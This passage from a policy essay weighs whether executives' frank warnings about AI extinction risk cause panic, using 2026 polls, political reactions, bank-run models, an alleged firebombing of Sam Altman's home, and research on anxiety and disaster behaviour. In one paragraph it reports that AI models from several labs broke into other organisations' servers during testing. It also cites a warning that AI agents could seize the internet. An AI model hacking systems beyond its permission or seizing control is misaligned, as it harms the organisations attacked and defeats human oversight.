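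Insiders had resigned with similar warnings before, and far fewer people had noticed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days and had reached 169 million by September 13, according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. Hubinger's reply had 37.2 million views when Marcus copied it. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) counted the views of Coxon's posts as 100 million people, but one person can view a post several times, and many will have scrolled past it.

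The chief executives joined in on the weekend of September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to slow how fast they make AI more capable, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), he also warned that large groups of AI agents could perhaps seize control of the internet within a year, or even six months, if companies did not spend longer on safeguards. Asked about the resignation, he said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". Sam Altman wrote that pacing AI did not mean stopping it, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be".

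*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reported on September 23 that both CEOs had urged world leaders to work together on governing AI. Amodei continued to push for AI governance in November, when he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

The executives had also spoken out before September. In July, more than 1,100 people who worked at leading AI companies called on the US government, in an open letter, to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic were among them. In January, Amodei (2026) had explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* why he wanted people to discuss the risks carefully. He thought sensational voices on social media had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and made a backlash inevitable.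 His reason for measured language was that public opinion could turn against AI safety, not that the public could panic.

Of these statements, Hubinger's is the best test of premise 1 because it includes an outcome, a period and a probability. Coxon's thread gives no probability. But neither Hubinger nor Coxon ran a company, and a viewer might take the same sentence more seriously from a chief executive.

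### The political response

Politicians reacted within two days. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, describing a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu, also a Democrat, renewed his call for an AI kill switch. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had mostly argued for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and accepted that guardrails were needed. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, also a Democrat, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

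Coxon and Hubinger were not responsible for all of this. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a long blog essay, notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence on September 3, five days before the resignation. President Donald Trump, by contrast, said when asked on September 11 that he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about losing the AI race. He later called the fears a hoax.

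Murphy's language was heated, but demanding a law is part of a senator's job. The bill's sponsors and the president had an ordinary policy disagreement, which did not require anyone to act recklessly.

The public mostly wanted something milder than a ban. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey that Quinnipiac University Poll published on September 30, found that 47 percent of Americans wanted companies to slow the development of powerful AI, and 30 percent wanted them to stop until somebody could evaluate its safety. It also found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards, even if these slowed progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Amodei and Altman were asking for roughly the same policies. A single survey cannot show whether the public took these views from the executives or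 already held them.

### Polls before and after

A POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults, taken September 13 to 15, found that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. SmarterArticles compares this with an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53 percent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. It concludes that the warnings had raised belief in the danger.

That comparison does not work because YouGov asked how likely the outcome was, while POLITICO's pollster asked how big the risk was and offered "moderate" as an answer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could call the risk moderate and the outcome unlikely. Only 37 percent of POLITICO's respondents called the risk significant or destruction almost certain. Comparing that with YouGov's 53 percent would make fear appear to have fallen by 16 points, which would be just as misleading.

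Other pollsters worded the question differently. In March 2026 YouGov asked about the end of the human race through any technology, without singling out AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports an early-summer survey of 3,008 registered voters.

| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
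| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument (Jain), May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| POLITICO, September 13–15, 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30, 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The two highest figures came after the warnings, as one would expect if the warnings had frightened people, but the two questions were also easy to agree with. A person can be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" threaten survival without being frightened, and 35 of Quinnipiac's 73 percentage points came from people who chose "somewhat concerned".

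Pollsters have occasionally repeated a question, which is much more useful than asking it once. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives. In September 53 percent said more harm, which the pollsters describe as little changed. If the warnings had terrified the country, that share would probably have risen noticeably, although a person can fear extinction in ten years and still find AI useful in daily life.

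YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Much of the liberal increase may have happened before Coxon resigned, so the difference between the two groups is more informative. Both lived through the same news that summer, which suggests that people took their view of the danger partly from their political side. Later in the month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar division, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

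The polls have no control group of Americans who did not hear the warnings, so they cannot isolate the warnings' effect, and many other things were increasing worry. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own had broken into three organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in August. According to PBS, these announcements had already prompted concern about AI systems going rogue.

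Worry was also rising more slowly for ordinary reasons. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that concern among young adults had kept climbing, with jobs prominent among their worries. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's thread spread so much further than earlier ones because anger about data centres had made the public ready to believe the worst of AI companies. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 77 percent of Americans in one survey worried about rising electricity prices.

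### Marketing, fantasy and "made up" worries

Hubinger's estimate appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and some people took it for advertising. Serazio (2026) makes the most careful version of this case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real, but argues that extravagant warnings also advertise the technology's power, because customers will assume that AI able to wipe out civilisation can also do routine tasks such as handling their email. He also points out that executives and researchers made much the same plea in an open letter of March 2023, and that investors then put hundreds of billions of dollars into the industry.

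Coxon told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company vested, so he gained nothing from a higher valuation. Hubinger could not say the same, since he still worked there. But warning that the company had no plan for controlling its future product would be an odd way to attract investors.

Serazio allows for this by calling the warnings a sales pitch "intentional or not", so the claim is about their effect, not the speaker's motive. The evidence for such an effect is thin. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, including in ones about organising book clubs and writing fan letters. If talk of extinction sold the product, one would expect the advertisements to at least hint at danger.

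The communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects instead to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing for its stock market listing by boasting of a $30 trillion market. This objection is compatible with wanting executives to say exactly what they fear.

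Marcus disputes the danger itself. He thinks Coxon gave useful testimony about what people inside the companies believe, and defends him against false claims about his career. Axios had called Coxon a low-level employee of four months, but he had already spent more than two years at OpenAI. Marcus doesn't accept the insiders' beliefs as evidence that the danger is real. He thinks engineers understand their models but have no special knowledge of war or of how societies resist attack, and that none of them has explained convincingly, even in vivid books or threads, how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill everyone to doing it.

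Marcus adds that a decade of such warnings has made the companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each one with more money. This bears on premise 3. If he is right, a warning's benefit (*B*) is negative, and executives have a reason to keep quiet that has nothing to do with panic. But he offers no evidence that separates the effect of the warnings from the effect of the products, and investors already had a reason to fund systems that kept improving.

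Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, was blunter and dismissed the worries as "made up". *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026), which quotes him, reports that Chinese authorities also treated them as fearmongering. If AI developers slowed down, they would buy Nvidia's chips more slowly. That is a reason to discount Huang's opinion, just as a coming share sale is a reason to discount Anthropic's, but it does not show that he is wrong.

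### Whether it was a panic

Axios wrote of an "online panic", and Vox of a "freakout". The events of September fit the first half of the definition of mass panic, the spread of fear, reasonably well. Lichtenberg compares the episode to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems increasingly plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or that the people he alarmed were foolish.

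The reckless or selfish acts that the definition also requires are harder to find. These observations would have counted:

- shoppers stripping stores of food or fuel, knowing that others would go without;
- crowds of savers draining banks;
- large numbers of people abandoning jobs, courses or dependants because they saw no future;
- drivers causing accidents as they fled the cities.

Axios and Lichtenberg describe none of these. Their evidence of alarm consists of views, posts, polls and politicians' statements. But they were writing within days, which left little time for slower kinds of recklessness to appear, and business and political reporters are not the first to hear about empty store shelves.

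Looking back on October 12, the SmarterArticles blogger wrote, "Nothing happened." The blogger asked why people who expect extinction carry on with household chores, and looked for boycotts, giant petitions and a bloc of single-issue voters. Someone looking that hard for changes in behaviour would probably have mentioned panic buying if there had been any. But this is one blogger's impression, and the essay's main evidence is the small turnout at PauseAI's march in London. That march took place in February, more than six months before the warnings, so its turnout doesn't measure the response to them. The July "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco, which illustrates *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026), also came before the warnings.

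The closest thing to flight was reported inside the industry. Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were frightened and quietly making contingency plans, and that some had looked at property in the countryside. Curiously, the only people reported to be thinking about leaving were those with the most information. However, this account is second-hand, and buying a remote house is not reckless.

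Some of the public reaction was closer to anger. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport treated Hubinger's post as a threat from Anthropic, his employer. Anger at someone who admits to risking other people's lives has grounds, and it is not harmful by itself.

Two other possible signs of panic, falling share prices and falling chatbot use, would have been hard to interpret. Share prices could not have shown a rush to sell Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither company was publicly traded yet. A fall in chip makers' shares could have been a sensible response to the senators' talk of restrictions, and a sudden drop in chatbot use could have been a calm protest.

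People were both worrying about AI and using it well before September. An earlier survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 67 percent of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the past month, although their outlook on it was negative. The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that people were using AI more while thinking worse of it.

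A reporter for Fortune (2026) wrote that doomsday posts like Coxon's left the public unsettled, anxious and unsure what to do next, but added that this was only how it felt to someone covering AI. The impression is plausible, given what experiments have found about threats that come without a useful action. Calls to helplines and visits to clinics would measure distress better than polls or reporters' impressions.

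The absence of reported panic counts against premise 2 only if many people were greatly frightened, and they may have stayed calm because they didn't believe the warnings. About half of POLITICO's respondents thought the AI leaders issuing the warnings were sincere. In Quinnipiac's survey, 74 percent had little or no trust in those leaders. Anyone who preferred not to worry could also cite the president. Even people who accept the danger may not feel it. In Jain's survey, 27 percent of voters expected AI to cause human extinction, but only about 2 percent both expected it and ranked AI among their two most important issues. So roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, hardly more than the 6 percent of all voters who did. These answers predate September, but they suggest that premise 1 is weaker than the headline figures imply.

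Still, the numbers are large enough to cast some doubt on premise 2. The 38 percent of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they were "very concerned" about human survival represent around 100 million adults. Suppose only one in 100 of them, or a million people, was truly terrified, and the rest were just being polite to the interviewer. If terrified people commonly panic, say one in three of them, then more than 300,000 Americans should have done something reckless that month, over twice as many as left their homes around Three Mile Island. Journalists could hardly have missed that many people fleeing or hoarding food, but could easily have missed them if they had only stopped paying into their pensions.

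## Harms of frank warnings other than mass panic

Somebody who stops paying into a pension because AI may kill everyone will be poorer in old age if there is no catastrophe, even if they never panicked. Harms like this make a better case for reticence than panic does. An executive could accept that mass panic is rare and still think that frank warnings set off bank runs, drive a few people to violence, leave many more anxious or hopeless, and push governments into bad laws. In premise 3, *pH* would then stand for the expected total of these harms. Premise 4 still applies, so silence would have to reduce them by more than a better-worded warning would.

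### Bank runs and empty shelves

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) how a run can ruin a sound bank even when every depositor behaves sensibly. This can happen because customers can withdraw their money at any time, while the bank has lent most of it out in long-term loans.

Suppose ten people each deposit $100, and the bank lends out the whole $1,000. The loans grow by half if the bank holds them for two years, but sell for only 80% of their value today. Anyone can withdraw $100 today, and those who wait share whatever is left after two years. If two people need their money early, the bank sells $250 of loans to pay them. The other $750 grows to $1,125, so the eight who waited get about $141 each.

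The table shows what one depositor can expect, depending on what the other nine do.

| Others who withdraw today | If the depositor waits | If the depositor withdraws too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $141 | $100 |
| 5 | $113 | $100 |
| 6 | $94 | $100 |
| 7 | $63 | $100 |
| 9 | Nothing | $80 on average |

A depositor should wait if they expect no more than five others to withdraw, and withdraw if they expect six or more. Everybody else can reason the same way, so two outcomes are stable, a calm one in which only the two people who need money withdraw it, and a run in which everyone tries to. The loans are equally good in both. An expert who said on television that this bank might fail could therefore be wrong at the time, but start a run that made the warning true by the evening.

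Real cases are rarely this simple. In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Savers queued outside its branches for days, until the government guaranteed their deposits. But the economist Hyun Song Shin later pointed out that Northern Rock had already lost much of its funding from institutional investors before the queues formed, so the news did not ruin a healthy bank. The guarantee worked as it does in the model, because savers no longer had a reason to hurry once they knew they would get their money back however many others withdrew.

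The runs on toilet paper and other goods in early 2020 had a similar structure. In *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), O'Connell, de Paula and Smith found that British demand rose mainly because more households than usual bought things like pasta and toilet paper, while the amount bought on each trip rose only slightly. Few of these shoppers were hoarding. Such a shortage also does much less damage than a bank run, because a supermarket gets another delivery, while a bank that sells its loans cheaply has lost the money for good.

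Face masks mattered more because hospitals needed them. In late February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people to stop buying masks and said they did not protect the general public. Five weeks later, the government recommended cloth face coverings. Adams had good reason to fear a run on masks, but he could have said that masks might help and that nurses needed them more. Some people would still have bought masks, but some also bought them after being told they didn't work, and that claim made the later advice harder to believe.

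Most warnings about catastrophic AI risk are not self-fulfilling in this way, because AI does not become more likely to kill everyone when the public expects it to. But a warning about a particular weakness could be. If an executive announced that AI could now break into a named bank, customers might withdraw their savings. US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, but businesses often hold more than that. It is sensible to tell the bank first and the public once the bank has fixed the fault, as security researchers normally do with software flaws. This justifies withholding the details for a short time, but not keeping quiet about the danger in general.

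Warnings can also encourage developers to race, because anyone who says that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful is also telling ambitious people that it is worth having. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that many people in AI safety avoided public attention partly because they feared starting a race. It also reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the danger to a wide audience, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. The book may therefore have helped bring about the danger it described. But that race is now years old, and its participants constantly advertise their models' abilities. If an executive kept announcing advances but said nothing about the danger, rivals would have just as much reason to hurry and one less reason to slow down.

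### The attack on Sam Altman's home

*Criminal Complaint*, sworn by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), gives the prosecution's account of two attacks on April 10, 2026. At about 3:37 am, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Sam Altman owns in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate but injuring nobody. At about 5 am, a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him and found incendiary devices, a lighter and a jug of kerosene.

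Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years. He has pleaded not guilty to local charges that include attempted murder. In July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

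The main evidence of motive is a three-part document that police found on him. According to Villalobos, the first part said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that anyone who urges others to kill "must lead by example". It also listed names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

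Longview Investigations, a journalism outlet, had interviewed Moreno-Gama in January, after he told one of its reporters that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". Prosecutors accuse Luigi Mangione of murdering the head of a health insurance company in 2024. Moreno-Gama said that the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, three prominent campaigners on AI risk, had drawn him in, and that their opponents mostly lacked good answers. Asked whether somebody should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much difference.

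His lawyers blame his mental health instead. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that in April they told reporters he had been in "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case "a property crime at best". By July they were attributing his behaviour to acute psychosis. Longview's interviewer had found him earnest and cogent, but that was a journalist's impression rather than a diagnosis, and a person's health can change a lot in three months. Both explanations could be right, since psychosis may have made him violent and what he had read about AI may have determined whom he attacked.

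Within days, people were arguing about who was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) quotes the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, who wrote that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite". Others replied that AI executives had often given the same warnings of disaster. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, complained of irresponsible talk about AI and said that such ideas "do have consequences".

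Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose, even when nobody calls for violence. As an earlier warning sign, she cited an incident in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath and is also quoted by Goldman, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause, and warned that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

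Warnings about extinction appear to have influenced the accused man, who said so himself three months before the attack. It is unknown whether he would have attacked somebody else without them. Quieter executives probably would not have made a difference, because the three people he named all worked outside the large AI companies. But executives who agree with such campaigners make the campaigners' arguments more believable, and Longview notes that the accused man's view of the danger matched that of some of the chief executives he allegedly wanted dead.

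People have also attacked or threatened others over AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Four days before the firebombing, somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". A Princeton-based group cited by the Inquirer counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. Transformer reports that many social media users cheered the attack on Altman's home, while people in AI safety condemned it. The users it quotes seem to have disliked rich executives more than they feared superintelligence.

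One attacker is not a mass panic, but a large audience makes rare acts likelier. If each listener has an independent chance *r* of turning violent because of a warning, the chance that at least one of *N* listeners does so is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

If *r* is one in 100 million, a talk to 1,000 people carries a risk of about 0.001 percent, and a post that reaches 100 million people carries one of 63 percent. Nobody knows the value of *r*, and it surely depends on the warning's wording. Still, someone who addresses a whole country should assume that a few listeners are dangerous or very ill.

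On the executives' own estimates of catastrophic AI risk, this harm is much smaller than the good an effective warning could do. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that hundreds of millions of people have grievances connected with AI, but fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. People whose names appear on a list of home addresses still have reason to worry. Executives have good reason to want bodyguards and calmer language to protect themselves and their colleagues, but people can easily present that concern as concern for the public.

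*Beyond Misuse* argues that violence over existential risk depends on believing both that the threat is credible and that lawful ways of stopping it are closed. Silence about the risk might weaken the first belief a little, but it would strengthen the second, since people who suspect a cover-up have less faith in hearings and elections. Veilleux-Lepage, the researcher behind this framework, also told The National (2026) that businessmen who describe AI as inevitable and disruptive can make vulnerable people desperate. Executives who stopped warning about AI but kept promising that it would transform everything could still have that effect.

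A more careful warning would therefore avoid presenting disaster as inevitable, condemn violence, and tell people about lawful ways to act. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece that blames apocalyptic language, also asks for calmer wording rather than silence. A leader of Stop AI told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people something else to do. Nobody has tested whether this approach works. Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Environmental extremists committed arson in the 1990s and 2000s, and a person who expects extinction within a few years may feel less able to wait for a vote.

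### Anxiety and fatalism

Distress probably affects far more people than violence does. Someone who believes AI may kill their children and knows of nothing useful to do about it may sleep badly, avoid the news or give up on long-term plans.

There is little good evidence on how often warnings about AI cause distress. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence* (Alkhalifah and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia, of whom 96 percent reported a fear of death connected with AI and 93 percent reported anxiety about meaninglessness. Since almost nobody disagreed, the questions can't have separated people who were suffering from those who found the subject worrying. The survey also did not test whether expert warnings had caused the anxiety.

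Researchers have studied climate anxiety for longer and with larger samples. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56 percent agreed that humanity was doomed, and more than 45 percent said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. These figures come from an online panel and do not measure mental illness. But even if only a tenth of those reporting this harm had a serious problem, that would be more than one young person in 25.

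In the same survey, young people who thought their government was failing to act, and who felt betrayed by it, tended to be more distressed. The causation could run either way, because distressed people may judge governments more harshly. If feeling betrayed does make distress worse, silence would be a risky way to reduce AI anxiety, since people would be even more upset to learn that executives had shared their fears and hidden them.

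Anxiety can also lead people to act. *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action* (Ogunbode, Doran and colleagues, 2022) covered 12,246 people in 32 countries. People who were more anxious about the climate had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the countries and did more to protect the environment in 24, but were more likely to be activists in only 12.

Fatalism is harder to find in surveys because it consists mostly of things that people do not do. In 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not save for retirement because he does not expect the world to be around. Soares works full time to prevent the disaster, so he is hardly resigned to it, but a listener who reasoned the same way about saving could lose a lot of money. Someone who does not save $3,000 a year from age 25 to 35 would have about $160,000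 less at 65, assuming a 5 percent annual return after inflation.

Vague warnings may cause more of this harm than precise ones. A woman who hears that AI will kill everyone soon has little reason to save. If she hears that an expert puts the chance at 10 percent within a decade, she should still expect to need a pension, because she will probably still be alive when the decade ends. Being frank includes stating the probability and the period, which shows people why they should keep attending lectures and seeing the dentist.

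Doctors have already had a similar debate about whether to withhold bad news. In a 1961 survey by Donald Oken, about 90 percent of American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, mainly because they feared taking away hope. In a similar survey in 1979, 97 percent preferred to tell them. Treatments had improved, so doctors had more hope to offer, and patients increasingly expected to make their own decisions. Doctors kept telling patients even when the cancer was incurable, but they learned to break the news more gently and to explain what would happen next.

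An executive who gives a warning on television cannot know each viewer, answer their questions or arrange to see them again, as a doctor can with a patient, and some viewers will be in the middle of a depression. Executives therefore have reason to choose their words carefully and to tell people where they can find help. Staying silent would spare these viewers only if nobody else warned them, and campaigners who have no comforting news to offer already do.

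### Hasty laws

Warnings can lead to bad laws even when the public stays calm. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) describe a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They argue that extreme language about AI can lead policymakers to adopt strict rules that slow or prevent useful innovation, and that reporters make this more likely by competing for the most outlandish claim. They accept that AI carries real risks and that many critics discuss them sensibly.

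Weiss-Blatt and colleagues take their examples of extreme language mostly from essays and opinion columns. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That year Michael Cuenco, an editor at *American Affairs*, called for an indefinite ban on AI with permanent prohibitions across several industries. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also list signs of a technopanic, including quasi-religious language, references to films like *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping regulation, and failure to mention the drawbacks of what the writer proposes.

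It is fair to criticize anyone who calls for a law without mentioning its downsides. If AI would have helped researchers find a cancer drug five years sooner, a ban would also cause deaths. It is less fair to treat calls for sweeping regulation as a sign of panic, because such regulation would be reasonable if the danger were as great as Yudkowsky thinks.

Germany's response to the Fukushima accident of March 2011 is evidence that fear can produce costly policy even when nobody riots or flees. The government shut down eight of the country's 17 nuclear reactors within months, and in June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated the cost to society at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from the coal plants that replaced the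 reactors. However, an earlier government had already planned to abandon nuclear power, so the accident revived and accelerated an existing policy.

Legislators have been much slower with AI. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, more than a year after the essays that worried Weiss-Blatt and colleagues. Frank warnings may speed up legislation, but the opposition is well funded. *Beyond Misuse* cites the journalist Brian Merchant's account of OpenAI joining a lobbying campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. According to Transformer, Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026.

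Some people who take the danger seriously also worry about bad laws. According to Transformer, the commentator Anton Leicht fears that a mass movement would drop existential risk from its programme and demand popular measures that don't necessarily make good policy, such as moratoriums on data centres. This worry is more precise than technopanic, since it concerns voters who are angry about several things at once and choose the wrong remedy. A developer could also respond to a badly designed ban by moving to a country with weaker rules.

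The reply is that voters who demand regulation are exercising judgement. They may judge badly, but so may voters who want no regulation, and few people suggest hiding AI's benefits in case the public becomes too enthusiastic. An executive who thinks a proposed law would backfire can explain why and suggest a better one. Keeping quiet about the danger to influence the vote would shift the decision from the people who bear the risk to someone with a large financial interest in the result.

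A careful warning can make hasty laws less likely. The speaker can separate what tests have shown from what they suspect, admit a proposed rule's drawbacks, and favour measures that legislators can reverse, such as rules that expire unless parliament renews them. Legislators could also decide in stages, unlike officials responding to swine flu in 1976, by requiring safety tests now and deciding about bans when the results arrive. That takes time, and legislators who first learn about the dangers of AI from a disaster are likely to be in at least as much of a hurry as Germany's parliament, which voted less than four months after an accident.

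## Whether the disaster findings apply to AI warnings

Most of the evidence on panic comes from fires, floods, crowd crushes and false alerts, which differ in many ways from an executive's statement that AI might kill everyone. Quarantelli drew his conclusions mainly from disasters that strike a single community, and he thought that much larger catastrophes differ in kind as well as in size. His findings are therefore a poor guide to how people would behave if AI were already killing millions. But the argument that warnings cause panic concerns how people behave after a warning, while society is still functioning normally.

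### A distant danger that nobody can see

Panic flight requires a sudden threat in a confined space. Hearing a warning about the next ten years doesn't put people in that situation, and they can carry on with what they were doing.

The distance also removes the cues that help people believe a warning. Residents who hear a flood warning can check the river, but people who look for signs of dangerous AI mostly find a chatbot that helps with homework. Each uneventful day seems to be evidence against the warning, even though a sudden loss of control might follow many such days. The lack of cues makes fear and panic less likely, but it also makes warnings less useful.

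People around Three Mile Island reacted strongly to a danger they couldn't see, but they knew which power station it came from and that the emergency had already begun. An executive who warns about AI in general doesn't say where or when a disaster might happen.

### Nowhere to run

A family living near the reactor could drive to relatives 50 miles away, but they couldn't drive out of reach of an AI that could kill everyone, so they would have little reason to flee. They could still rush to withdraw cash or buy food, because people who get there first avoid the shortage. More often, people who see a serious threat and nothing useful to do about it will probably avoid the subject, as fear-appeal theory predicts.

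The more encouraging disaster findings also apply less well to AI warnings because there is nothing for listeners to do. Quarantelli reports that survivors typically carry out more than 90 percent of rescues themselves, and that people converge on a disaster site to help. Viewers of a television interview have no one to rescue and no site to go to. Some viewers will also think the speaker is lying, so the audience may not feel the shared predicament that seems to draw strangers together in an emergency. Disaster research gives some reason to expect calm after an AI warning, but much less to expect solidarity.

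### A probability that experts dispute

A flood agency usually speaks for most of the experts. Someone who checks a warning about AI, however, finds one scientist who puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent, another who considers the idea fanciful, and a president who calls it a hoax. People who check a warning normally act once their sources agree, but these sources may not agree for years. Until they do, anyone who wants to stay calm can choose to believe an expert who dismisses the risk.

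Listeners may also be thinking of a different danger than the speaker is. In the September Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

Hearing a disagreement can change people's opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard lecture that included a two-sided conversation. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Most of the public are closer to the newcomers, so a frank explanation might alarm them more than it alarms people who have followed the debate. But the event was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the newcomers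 it attracted were probably more open to the book's message than most people.

Uncertainty can also make fear worse, as it did on Oxford Street, where people ran partly because they didn't know where the threat was. But they thought the danger was already there, whereas people who are unsure whether a danger will ever exist have time to argue about it.

### What people did about nuclear war

Most disaster studies cover hours or days, while people may have to live with the risk from AI for years. The closest long-lasting parallel is the threat of nuclear war, which was also man-made. A nuclear war could have killed most of the people who worried about it, and one person could do little to prevent it. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, dating back to 1945, of American adults and college students.

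In the early 1980s, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in a Chicago survey at one in two. About 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s. The Pittsburgh figure is close to what some AI researchers now say about extinction. For someone with 40 years left to live, and a risk that stays constant, the chance of war within ten years would be:

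1 − (2/3)^(10/40) ≈ 0.10

That is about 10 percent, just below the estimate that Evan Hubinger published in September 2026.

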